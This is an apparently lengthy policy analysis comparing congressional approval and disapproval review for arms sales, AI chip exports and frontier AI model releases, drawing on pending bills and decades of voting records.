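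Suppose the administration has approved a shipment and Congress will not act. Let *b* be the benefit if the shipment is harmless, *h* the harm if it is harmful, and *p* the probability that it is harmful. The expected value of allowing the shipment is (1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*, and the value of barring it is about zero, so barring it is better whenever *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *h*). If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, a probability of harm above about 5 percent justifies barring the shipment. If the government could recall the goods in time to prevent half the harm, the threshold would be about 9 percent.

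Irreversibility lowers the level of risk at which a shipment should wait, but it does not by itself show that Congress should have to approve anything. Disapproval review also takes place before the goods leave, and 30 days' notice is enough to stop a shipment if Congress uses the time. The case for requiring approval therefore also depends on Congress often failing to stop shipments it should stop. This is plausible where a president can veto a resolution of disapproval and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto, but less so where Congress is silent because nobody has found anything wrong.

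The formula also leaves out any harm done by a refusal, and there may be some. An ally that needed ammunition in March cannot use an approval that arrives in September. If refusing chip sales sends customers to Huawei, as David Sacks and others on his side argue, *b* should include the value of keeping those customers, and the case for barring the sale is weaker.

Goods also differ in how permanent their effects are. A rifle can last for decades with little support from its maker, while a fighter jet needs spare parts, which lets the seller keep some influence. Chips seem to fall in between. They become outdated within a few years and Congress can stop the next shipment, but an AI model trained on them can outlast them and is easy to copy. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for large shipments that would let a buyer do something it otherwise could not. Khawam reports that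 the administration's January 2026 rule would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories would produce that year. The case is weaker for a sale of a few hundred chips to a hospital, but Krishnamoorthi's bill would treat both sales alike unless the department used the humanitarian exception.

### Delay, bargaining and too many votes

Opponents of approval votes for arms sales say Congress already has enough influence, because administrations consult its committees informally and drop some sales before proposing them. Lumpe replies that this influence fails when a president is determined to sell. In 2019, majorities in both houses voted against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed their resolutions. If the sales had required approval, those majorities could have blocked them by voting no. John Ramming Chappell,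 an expert on arms export law whom Giroti interviewed, adds that officials would consult Congress earlier and more seriously if they needed its votes.

Some lawmakers want less review, at least for friendly countries. Warren Davidson, who defended Mast's chip bill in committee, also proposed raising the value at which the president must notify Congress of an arms sale. *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2025) says this would cut red tape and help arm allies. *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales* (Transparency International U.S.) answers that most delays come from the executive branch and limited factory capacity, not from Congress. That is a fair reply to complaints about the present system, in which Congress seldom votes, but requiring a vote before a sale can proceed could add delays. Exempting allies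 would do more to address that concern, provided that one member could not cancel the exemption.

The costs to chip exporters are harder to avoid. Mast's bill would create uncertainty for Chinese buyers, and making each sale wait for a vote with no set date would make that uncertainty worse. Krishnamoorthi's bill has officials weigh the economic effect on American companies, but its supporters presumably accept some lost sales for the sake of caution.

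A required vote also gives members something to bargain with. If a sale is two votes short, a senator can ask for a military base or a bridge in return for support. The 2023 House bill limits this by requiring that a resolution contain only the approval and by banning amendments in the Senate, but it cannot prevent promises about other bills. Such bargaining might also weaken the check that supporters want. Lumpe expects arms makers to lobby so hard that Congress would refuse a sale only in extraordinary circumstances. Even then, the bargaining over each sale could be costly.

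The most common objection is that Congress would become paralysed. Giroti replies that a simple majority is easier to assemble than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and that a sale without majority support may be too controversial to make. Her first point is misleading, because a sale's supporters now need only a third of one house to sustain a veto, but would need a majority to approve the sale. She also cites Chappell's point that Congress approved arms for Ukraine quickly. This shows that Congress can act fast when most members support a cause, but not that it would find time for routine sales.

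The number of votes therefore matters. Lumpe and a coalition of advocacy groups estimate that the arms sales bills would cover about 60 cases a year. If senators used all 14 hours of debate allowed on each, they would spend 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour days. They would probably deal with most sales in minutes, but a determined minority could use the full debate time to hold up other business.

Supporters say that Congress could approve many sales in one package. The Senate bill would allow this because it accepts approval through a joint resolution "or other provision of law", which could include a list of sales in the annual defence bill. The 2023 House bill defines a joint resolution as one that approves a single offer, licence, lease or loan and does nothing else. A package would not fit that definition, so it might not qualify for the Senate's guaranteed vote. The House bill's sponsors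 could fix this with a small amendment, but a member who objected to one sale in a package of thirty would still have to vote against all thirty or let that sale through.

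## The case for leaving single decisions to an agency: frontier model releases

None of the leading bills on frontier models would have Congress vote on individual releases. Their sponsors want Congress to write the rules once and let a regulator decide on each model.

These bills still have to set a default for when the regulator, rather than Congress, does not act. Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, whereas under a power to block, the developer can release it unless the regulator forbids it. The two rules have much the same effect if the regulator works quickly, but they differ when it is late, short of staff or unwilling to decide.

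### Why the bills leave Congress out

When an arms sale or a chip export reaches Congress, an official has already made a decision about it. A model release is a private company's decision, so a bill would first have to create a regulator whose decisions Congress could review. So far, sponsors have proposed a regulator but no congressional review.

There are some good reasons to leave decisions about individual releases to an agency. Congress cannot run the tests needed to judge a model. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley (a Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (a Democrat), testers would attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the testers would also examine its training data and its weights, the numbers inside a model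 that turn an input into an output. Some of the results would have to stay secret, because a clear account of how a model helps build a weapon would help someone build one. Releases also come too often for members of Congress to study each one.

Supporters add that a regulator can change its tests as models change. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law. He wants independent verifiers to assess models, and thinks it would be a mistake to write perfect rules and freeze them.

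Even a group that wants Congress to review chip exports takes this view of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which praised Mast's chip bill, joined 19 other organisations in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but not for congressional votes on single models.

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Lawmakers then moved towards a lighter approach, in which developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Trump administration spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026). Attitudes changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic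 announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills.

### How the government reviews models now

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would make approval a legal condition of release. The act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. That fairly describes how developers have behaved but understates how much the law would change.

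The June executive order is the formal basis for the current reviews, and its early-access scheme is voluntary. OpenAI still held back GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to.

The clearest use of legal force was the Commerce Department's demand that Anthropic get an export licence for Mythos and Fable. The department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to control what goes to foreigners, not to test whether a product is safe to release at home. The department has since lifted the controls, leaving open whether the law allows such an order.

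Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has since gone further by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law requiring them to do so.

Today, a developer can lawfully release its model if the government says nothing. If the government asks for a delay, the developer will probably wait, partly because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. The developer also cannot know what standard it has to meet, because the administration has not published its framework. MONITOR would replace this informal pressure with a legal duty.

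### If the regulator does nothing

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. Private bodies known as independent verification organizations would carry out assessments, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the developer could not release the model. A clause that treated a missed deadline as approval would reverse this, and could matter more than whether the bill is described as licensing.

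The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government testers inside AI companies to examine models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This suggests a mixed default, in which a company would have to wait for its model to be tested but would not need anyone's permission once the model passed.

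Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have little more than an emergency power to halt a model, so a model would be released unless the secretary acted. Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

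The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first in July as H.R. 9925, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revision lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it leaves stronger state laws in place.

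The July version shows how a power to block can work. A developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for a response. To stop the model, the commerce secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), he can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but that order expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless he renews it on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A developer that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

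The test for an order is broader than it sounds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might give "imminent" its everyday meaning, which would make the power much narrower.

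Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, gives the regulator the least power. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. If the department does nothing, the developer can release the model, and it stays available while the department argues its case.

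| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Independent verifiers | Government testers inside the company | Independent verifiers | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| If the regulator does nothing | The model waits | It goes out during the first 18 months; after that it probably waits for its test | The model goes out | The model goes out |
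| Who can stop the model | The regulator, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time in the July version | A federal court |

Other proposals divide in the same way. In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the stricter default, under which nobody could deploy an advanced system that had not complied with their testing programme.

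### A lab notifies a model and the regulator is late

Suppose a large lab tells the regulator on 1 March that it plans to release a model on 31 March. The assessors are busy with another company's model, so they do not finish testing this one until 30 April, when they find that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon.

Under MONITOR, the lab cannot release the model in April, so the public never gets the dangerous version. If the assessors had found nothing wrong, the lab would have lost a month of sales and its customers a month of use.

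Under the July version of FRONTIER, the lab publishes its report and releases the model on 31 March. The verifier must refer the danger to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding it, which in this case means by 3 May. If the secretary issues a provisional order that day, it lasts until 17 June. A final order issued on 17 June lasts until 15 September. If the secretary is late again in September, the order lapses and the lab can put the model back on sale, whether or not it has fixed the problem.

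During the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months, the lab can also release on 31 March unless the secretary issues an emergency order. After that, it would probably have to wait for the government's testers, though testers who already work inside the company are less likely to be a month late. Under Anthropic's draft, the lab releases on time, and the department can start preparing a court case in May. Under current practice, the lab can release on 31 March, but it will probably wait for the results if the White House asks it to.

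The month matters most if the lab publishes the model's weights. Anyone could have copied them by 30 April, and no order could get the copies back. The July version of FRONTIER lists the release of weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment, but the developer would still only have to publish a report. If a model stays on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off. A regulator with few staff could therefore reasonably license releases of weights and rely on a power to block other releases. None of the four proposals is based on that distinction.

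### Too few testers, and too friendly

A licensing rule depends on the agency's ability to carry it out. OpenAI has proposed a check before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the check will have real force only if the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can keep pace with every frontier release.

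Suppose that five labs each finish four models a year and the regulator can assess sixteen. Under licensing, the queue grows by four models a year, which puts officials under pressure to rush. If models can instead be released unless the regulator blocks them, four a year go out without an assessment. Companies waiting for a licence will complain, but hardly anyone will notice the unassessed models. Licensing therefore gives Congress a stronger reason to pay for enough testers, though the complaints could also lead it to abolish the licence.

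An agency can also come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Private verifiers are especially vulnerable to it because developers hire them. In Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects such auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The July version of FRONTIER does better. The regulator would license only verifiers that had shown they were independent of the industry. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had found the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults, although the penalty would come only after something had gone wrong.

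Government testers do not depend on fees from the companies they test, but those who spend years inside a company may come to share its views or hope to work there. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. That seems right, since private verifiers in a new market would have very few clients and could not afford to lose one.

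Industry groups worry more about what the assessors would learn. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the audits and data-sharing in a bipartisan House proposal could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same concern applies to any serious test, whether or not developers need the regulator's approval to release a model.

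### A president who wants the release

The president can fire the commerce secretary at any time. In the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary appoints the official who runs the new system, without a Senate vote. A verifier has to refer a dangerous model to the secretary, but the secretary only has to consider issuing an order. A president who wanted the model released could tell him not to act on the referral. The developer would have no reason to go to court. The bill requires the secretary to send Congress his orders, which would show the models he stopped, but it does not require him to report each referral he turns down.

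Licensing makes this a little harder, because an official has to approve the model and may later have to explain the approval at a hearing. But it also lets a president punish a company by leaving its application unanswered, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its experience in June. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". The draft would do that, but it would also make an honest official with good evidence take the same slow route through the courts.

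A law could deal with stalling more directly by letting a developer ask a court to order the agency to decide by a fixed date. The model would still not be released until the agency decided, and the court would not have to judge whether the model was safe.

The July version of FRONTIER also tries to constrain the executive branch by making emergency orders the only way any federal official can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that reason, as the Commerce Department arguably did in June. They could still use them for a different stated reason, such as protecting military technology.

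### Giving Congress a smaller vote

Congress could leave decisions about single models to the regulator and vote on the standards the regulator applies. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the regulator would have 180 days to issue rules on what a safety framework must contain and who can be a verifier. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress cancel most federal rules by joint resolution, so Congress could disapprove these standards without a new procedure.

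If Congress had to approve the standards first, its failure to vote could help or hurt developers, depending on the system. Under a power to block releases, developers would keep following their own rules and releasing models. Under licensing, the regulator could be left with no standard to apply, and every new model might have to wait.

A vote makes more sense for a standard that amounts to national policy. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would affect the whole industry, would come up rarely, and would not depend on secret test results for one model. Congress could let CAISI impose it at once but require a vote to extend it past a deadline, much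 as the War Powers Resolution does for military operations.

Congress may need to act on some parts of the standard in any case. The July version of FRONTIER covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations to train. The regulator can raise this threshold but cannot lower it. If developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law until Congress changes it.

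Congress could also review exemptions. Suppose the law requires a licence and the president wants to release a model that has failed its assessment, perhaps because the armed forces or hospitals need it. The law could allow this only if Congress approves, or only after 30 days' notice in which Congress could disapprove. Members would vote on a few unusual cases, with the regulator's finding in front of them. Requiring approval would be better for these cases, because the regulator has already found a danger and inaction by Congress should not override that finding. For a model still waiting for the regulator's decision, the 30-day notice might be enough.

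The Hawley-Blumenthal bill brings Congress back in later. The energy secretary, who would run the testing programme, would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and would then update it every year. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, says the plan could recommend licensing or a new agency. But the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains. Without renewal, developers could release untested models, which is the same weakness as in Krishnamoorthi's chip bill. The sponsors could avoid this by making the ban on untested models permanent and putting the expiry date on the regulator's power to grant exemptions.

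## How often disapproval has stopped anything: arms sales and federal rules

By December 2025, Congress had used resolutions of disapproval to cancel 42 federal rules, so the main criticism of disapproval review, that it never stops anything, is too broad. It is very nearly true of arms sales, for which the resolution "has never worked," according to Legis1, a political news service. Most of the canceled rules came from a president who had just left office, whereas an arms sale nearly always comes from the president who would have to sign the resolution against it.

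### Which sales Congress sees

The arms sales law covers sales by the American government and sales by American companies, which need a State Department licence. Company sales are the closer parallel to chip exports, but members of Congress have mostly challenged government sales. Of the 298 resolutions of disapproval the Congressional Research Service had counted by late 2024, only 27 concerned company sales.

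Congress set the main thresholds for notice in 1981, at $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for other articles and services. It has not raised them since, so inflation has brought sales that are steadily smaller in real terms under review. Design and construction services require notice from $200 million, and commercial firearms exports from $1 million. For NATO members and the five other close partners (Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand), the thresholds are $25 million for major equipment, $100 million for other articles and services, and $300 million for design and construction.

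The 15 days' notice for these partners is hardly enough time to enact a law, so for government sales to them, a senator can move to take a resolution from the committee after five days instead of ten. That leaves about ten days for the Senate, the House and the president to act, and the House still cannot bypass a committee that does not act. The Senate vote on taking the resolution from committee is usually decisive, because most recent attempts to reach the floor have failed at that step.

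### 298 resolutions

In 2022 the Congressional Research Service counted 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions of disapproval since 1974. Its December 2024 list has 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions. Members have introduced more since then, but the Service repeated in March 2026 that Congress had never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. No concurrent resolution has blocked one either.

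The total makes the record look worse than it is. On 7 September 1976, senators introduced 61 resolutions against sales ranging from missiles for Norway to helicopter parts for Iran. On 5 June 2019, seven senators introduced another 22, one for each sale in a package. Those two days account for more than a quarter of the list. Committees released only three of the 171 concurrent resolutions, so nearly all of those were closer to protests than to serious attempts to block a sale.

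One joint resolution, on a major arms sale to Jordan, did become law in 1985, and President Reagan postponed the sale until at least early 1986. The Congressional Research Service does not count this as blocking a sale. It was only a delay, but a delay would still be of some use for goods that lose their value quickly, such as AI chips.

### The sales that came closest

The table gives the votes against each sale first.

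| Year | Sale | Senate | House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and missiles for Saudi Arabia | 48–52 | 301–111 | Sale went ahead, with written commitments |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | 73–22, then 66–34 to override the veto | 356–62 | Sale went ahead without the Stinger missiles |
| 2019 | Bomb production and parts for Saudi Arabia | 53–45, then 45–40 to override | 238–190 | Veto stood |
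| 2020 | F-35 fighters for the United Arab Emirates | 47–49 | No vote | Motion failed |
| 2025 | Arms for the United Arab Emirates | 39–56 | No vote | Motion failed |
| 2026 | Bulldozers for Israel | 40–59 | No vote | Motion failed |

In 1981, majorities in both houses could still stop a sale without the president's approval. The House voted against the Saudi sale on 14 October. Reagan then made written commitments to Congress about the sale, and two weeks after the House vote, the Senate fell three votes short of a majority against it.

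Congress came even closer to blocking the 1986 sale. On 8 April, Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoons, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Congress passed a resolution of disapproval in May, with only 22 senators and 62 representatives siding with Reagan. He vetoed it on 21 May and told Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, the same day that he would drop the Stingers. On 5 June, the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. At least seven senators who had opposed the original package must have changed sides, probably in large part because of the Stinger concession. One more Senate vote would probably have blocked the sale, since the House had opposed it by well over the two-thirds majority needed for an override.

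That contest took 58 days from the notice to the last vote. Mast's original chip bill would give Congress 30 days for the whole process.

In 2019 opponents of arms sales won majorities in Congress but fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Trump administration had announced 22 emergency transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth more than $8 billion (Sharp, Blanchard and Thomas, 2019, *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East*). The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, but the House took up only three. Trump vetoed those three, and each override attempt in the Senate failed by 11 or 12 votes.

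Since then, opponents have not won a vote in either house. The Senate refused to take up resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia in 2021 (30 to 67), Egypt in 2022 (19 to 80) and Turkey in 2024 (13 to 79). In November 2024, three resolutions against arms for Israel each got 17 to 19 votes. A resolution against arms for the Emirates failed 39 to 56 in June 2025 (Plural Policy, *SJRES 54*, 2025).

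Opposition to arming Israel has since grown quickly, but only within one party. On 15 April 2026, Bernie Sanders forced votes on blocking the sale of $295 million of bulldozers and $151.8 million of 1,000-pound bombs. The first resolution got 40 votes and the second 36, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026). The campaign began with 11 votes, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Overwhelming Majority of Democratic Caucus Opposing Arms Sales*. AP's *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026) reported that every Republican opposed both resolutions. In September a related motion, asking for a report on Israel's human rights practices, got 47 votes and lost by four, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). A good election could turn 47 votes into a majority, but is unlikely to produce the 67 needed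 to override a veto.

### Emergencies that skip the review

A president can also use the emergency waiver to skip the waiting period. The president must give Congress a detailed justification, but the law does not require the weapons to be ready for delivery. Congress can still vote against the sale, as it did in 2019, but the sale can go ahead before the vote.

Presidents of both parties have used this power. The Biden administration invoked it for Ukraine in 2022, for Israel twice in December 2023, and for Ukraine twice in 2024. The second Trump administration used it for Israel in February 2025, and much more heavily after the war with Iran began. It declared an emergency on 6 March 2026 to sell bombs to Israel, and again on 19 March to sell radars, missiles and other equipment to the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait. The 19 March sales came to more than $20 billion, according to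 a March statement from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2026). Another round followed at the start of May, the third of the war according to Truthout's *Trump Bypasses Congress on $8.6B Arms Deal*.

Sources disagree about the size of the May round. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) lists sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the Emirates. In a May statement (2026), Meeks's office put the total at over $25 billion and said that only one of the cases had weapons ready for immediate export. Part of the gap may come from upgrades to sales that Congress had already reviewed, because a large enough upgrade counts as a new sale. The Congressional Record (2026) for 12 May shows that the emergency also covered an upgrade for Bahrain to a sale that Congress first heard about in May 2019. It is odd to treat an upgrade to a seven-year-old sale as an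 emergency, although a war can make old equipment urgent.

The president can also set aside the arms sales law without an emergency. The Foreign Assistance Act allows this for up to $750 million of cash sales a year, with no more than $500 million going to any one country. The president must first consult the foreign affairs and appropriations committees and tell Congress that the sale is vital to American security.

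When a president waives the review of an arms sale, Congress loses the weeks in which members can ask questions and bargain, which matter even though no resolution has ever blocked a sale. The Senate's votes of April 2026 show how little Congress can do after a waiver. The administration had used waivers for bulldozers in February 2025 and for bombs in March 2026, so the senators were apparently voting on sales it had already cleared. Mast's chip bill improves on the arms sales law because it has no emergency waiver.

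### Concessions without a winning vote

Supporters of disapproval review can argue that counting blocked sales misses most of the review's effect, because an administration that expects opposition may shrink a sale, attach conditions or never propose it. The Congressional Research Service supports part of this argument. It finds that strong opposition has affected the timing and contents of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others.

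There are few documented cases of a president making concessions to avoid disapproval. The clearest is from 1986, when Reagan dropped a named weapon while trying to save his veto. The 1981 commitments also lasted, as Congress passed a law in 1985 requiring the president to certify, before delivering the radar aircraft, that they had been met. The threat was credible in both cases because the Senate was close to voting against Reagan even though his own party controlled it. Trump was much further from losing an override vote in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service records no similar concession from him.

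In March 2016, an attempt to force a vote against the sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan failed. Members also objected to paying for the aircraft with American military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired in late May. In a sense, Congress did stop this sale, but through its control over the subsidy rather than a resolution of disapproval. That control would not help Congress block sales of AI chips, which Chinese companies buy with their own money.

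Informal holds probably stop more sales than formal disapproval does, but a president can ignore them. Trump had done so twice in his current term by the time the Stimson Center published *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*. One was a hold in February 2025 on arms for Israel, based on concerns about how Israel would use them in Gaza. That April, he signed an executive order meant to speed up government arms sales.

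It is hard to say how many sales Congress has changed in this way, partly because the process is designed to be private. The early notices are classified. Tina Kaidanow, then a senior State Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that confidentiality lets members raise concerns without harming relations with the buyer. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate, since members like to take credit for changes and officials like to show that they listened.

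Better records would help, but they wouldn't show exactly how many sales Congress stopped. Suppose the State Department sends the committees 100 early notices and 90 of the sales later reach the formal stage. Holds could have stopped the other ten, but the buyers could also have run out of money or chosen French aircraft. Ten would be the most that Congress could have stopped at that stage. That figure would leave out sales that officials never raised because they expected an objection, and sales that went ahead in a smaller form.

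Holds probably matter a great deal when an administration cares about its relations with the committees and very little when it doesn't, which makes them a poor basis for a new law on chips. The Commerce Department has no comparable 50-year habit of clearing sales with Congress, and Mast's bill would not create one. The bill could at least make the effects of holds easier to measure by requiring the department to list, with reasons, each application it withdrew or changed after notifying the committees.

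### Federal rules after a change of president

On the day it rejected Sanders's resolutions, the Senate also voted 51 to 49 to take up a resolution against a Biden-era moratorium on mining in a national forest in northern Minnesota. Both houses had passed that resolution before the end of April, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It needed the same majorities as a resolution against an arms sale, but Trump had less reason to veto it because it overturned Biden's policy rather than his own.

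The mining resolution came under the Congressional Review Act. When Congress cancels a rule under the act, courts cannot review the result, and the agency may not issue another rule "in substantially the same form" (Hart-Curran 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*). The ban on similar rules makes the act stronger than the arms sales law, which lets a president propose a similar sale again.

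Trump signed 22 of these resolutions in 2025, more than presidents had signed in all earlier years combined, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). The yearly totals below come from that count and Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*.

| Year | Rules cancelled | President |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 | Clinton |
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush, first year |
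| 2002–2016 | 0 | Bush, then Obama |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump, first year |
| 2018 | 1 | Trump |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden, first year |
| 2022–2024 | 0 | Biden |
| 2025 (to 11 December) | 22 | Trump, first year of second term |
| 2026 | At least one resolution passed both houses | Trump |

Of the 42 disapproval resolutions that became law by December 2025, 41 were enacted in the first calendar year of a new presidency. Hart-Curran dates all 16 from Trump's first term to 2017, which would make it 42 of 42. In each of those years, the new president's party also controlled both houses. Those conditions don't guarantee that any resolution will become law, since Barack Obama took office in 2009 with large majorities and signed none.

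The Congressional Review Act has worked no better against a sitting president's own rules than the arms sales law has against arms sales. Presidents had vetoed 17 resolutions by the end of 2025, including 11 that Biden vetoed in 2023 and 2024. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* shows that none of the 17 repealed a rule.

A provision known as the lookback lets Congress disapprove some of a previous president's rules. If an agency issues a rule late in one session of Congress, the next session gets a new chance to disapprove it. The lookback period covers the last 60 days on which the Senate or the House was in session, whichever goes back further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning*. Because Congress is often away, those 60 days can span nearly five months. When Trump returned to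 office in January 2025, Congress could disapprove Biden's rules from 16 August 2024 onwards, according to the American Action Forum.

Republicans have lately extended the act further, to decisions far outside the usual period. The Forum's tracker includes resolutions against an April 2022 decision on oil land in Alaska. This is possible because Congress's time to act starts only when an agency submits a rule, and agencies had not treated many land plans as rules. Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026) found no sign in February that the effort was slowing. Fewer resolutions then became law for a while, judging by the Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026), which still counted 22 for the current Congress on 18 April. But the Senate had another on its floor schedule on 2 December, against a federal rule on pollution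 from ships docked in California, according to Newsroom America. The act may therefore be turning into a tool a majority can use throughout a presidency, though still mainly against earlier presidents' decisions.

Defenders of the act see it as a working check. Cramer (2026), a Republican senator from North Dakota, cites its sponsors' 1996 assurance that if concerns about a rule are serious enough, "Congress can stop the rule". In practice, Congress has done so rarely, and only when the president agreed. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, and Congress has cancelled roughly four in every 10,000. Most of the rest were routine, and nobody would have wanted a vote on them, which is an argument for letting rules take effect by default.

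### Licences already used up

The history of disapproving federal rules offers little support for using disapproval review on chip exports. A rule stays in force until someone repeals it, so a new Congress can still prevent most of its future effects, but a licence to export chips is used up as the chips are delivered.

Suppose the Commerce Department approves the sale of 60,000 chips on 1 October 2028, and the seller ships 10,000 at the end of each month. A new president takes office on 20 January 2029 and signs a resolution disapproving the licence on 1 March. By then the seller has shipped 50,000 chips, so the resolution stops only the last 10,000. If the department had approved the sale a year earlier, all 60,000 would have shipped before the resolution was signed.

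This example also favors Congress, because Mast's bill has no lookback. Unless members added one, they would have to pass an ordinary law to block the sale. A lookback like the one for federal rules would cover only about the last five months of a four-year term, so an outgoing president could avoid it by approving his most controversial sales before August.

The new president would hardly need the resolution anyway. A resolution of disapproval spares an agency the long public process it normally has to go through to repeal a federal rule, but the new president's Commerce Department could revoke the licence on his first day and stop 30,000 chips instead of 10,000. Arms sales offer a small precedent. On 15 January 2021, five days before Biden took office, Gregory Meeks introduced two resolutions against sales of bombs to Saudi Arabia. Neither left committee, and Biden did not need them to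 hold back weapons that had not been delivered. A resolution against a licence would add something only if it also stopped later presidents from approving the same sale, as the Congressional Review Act does for rules.

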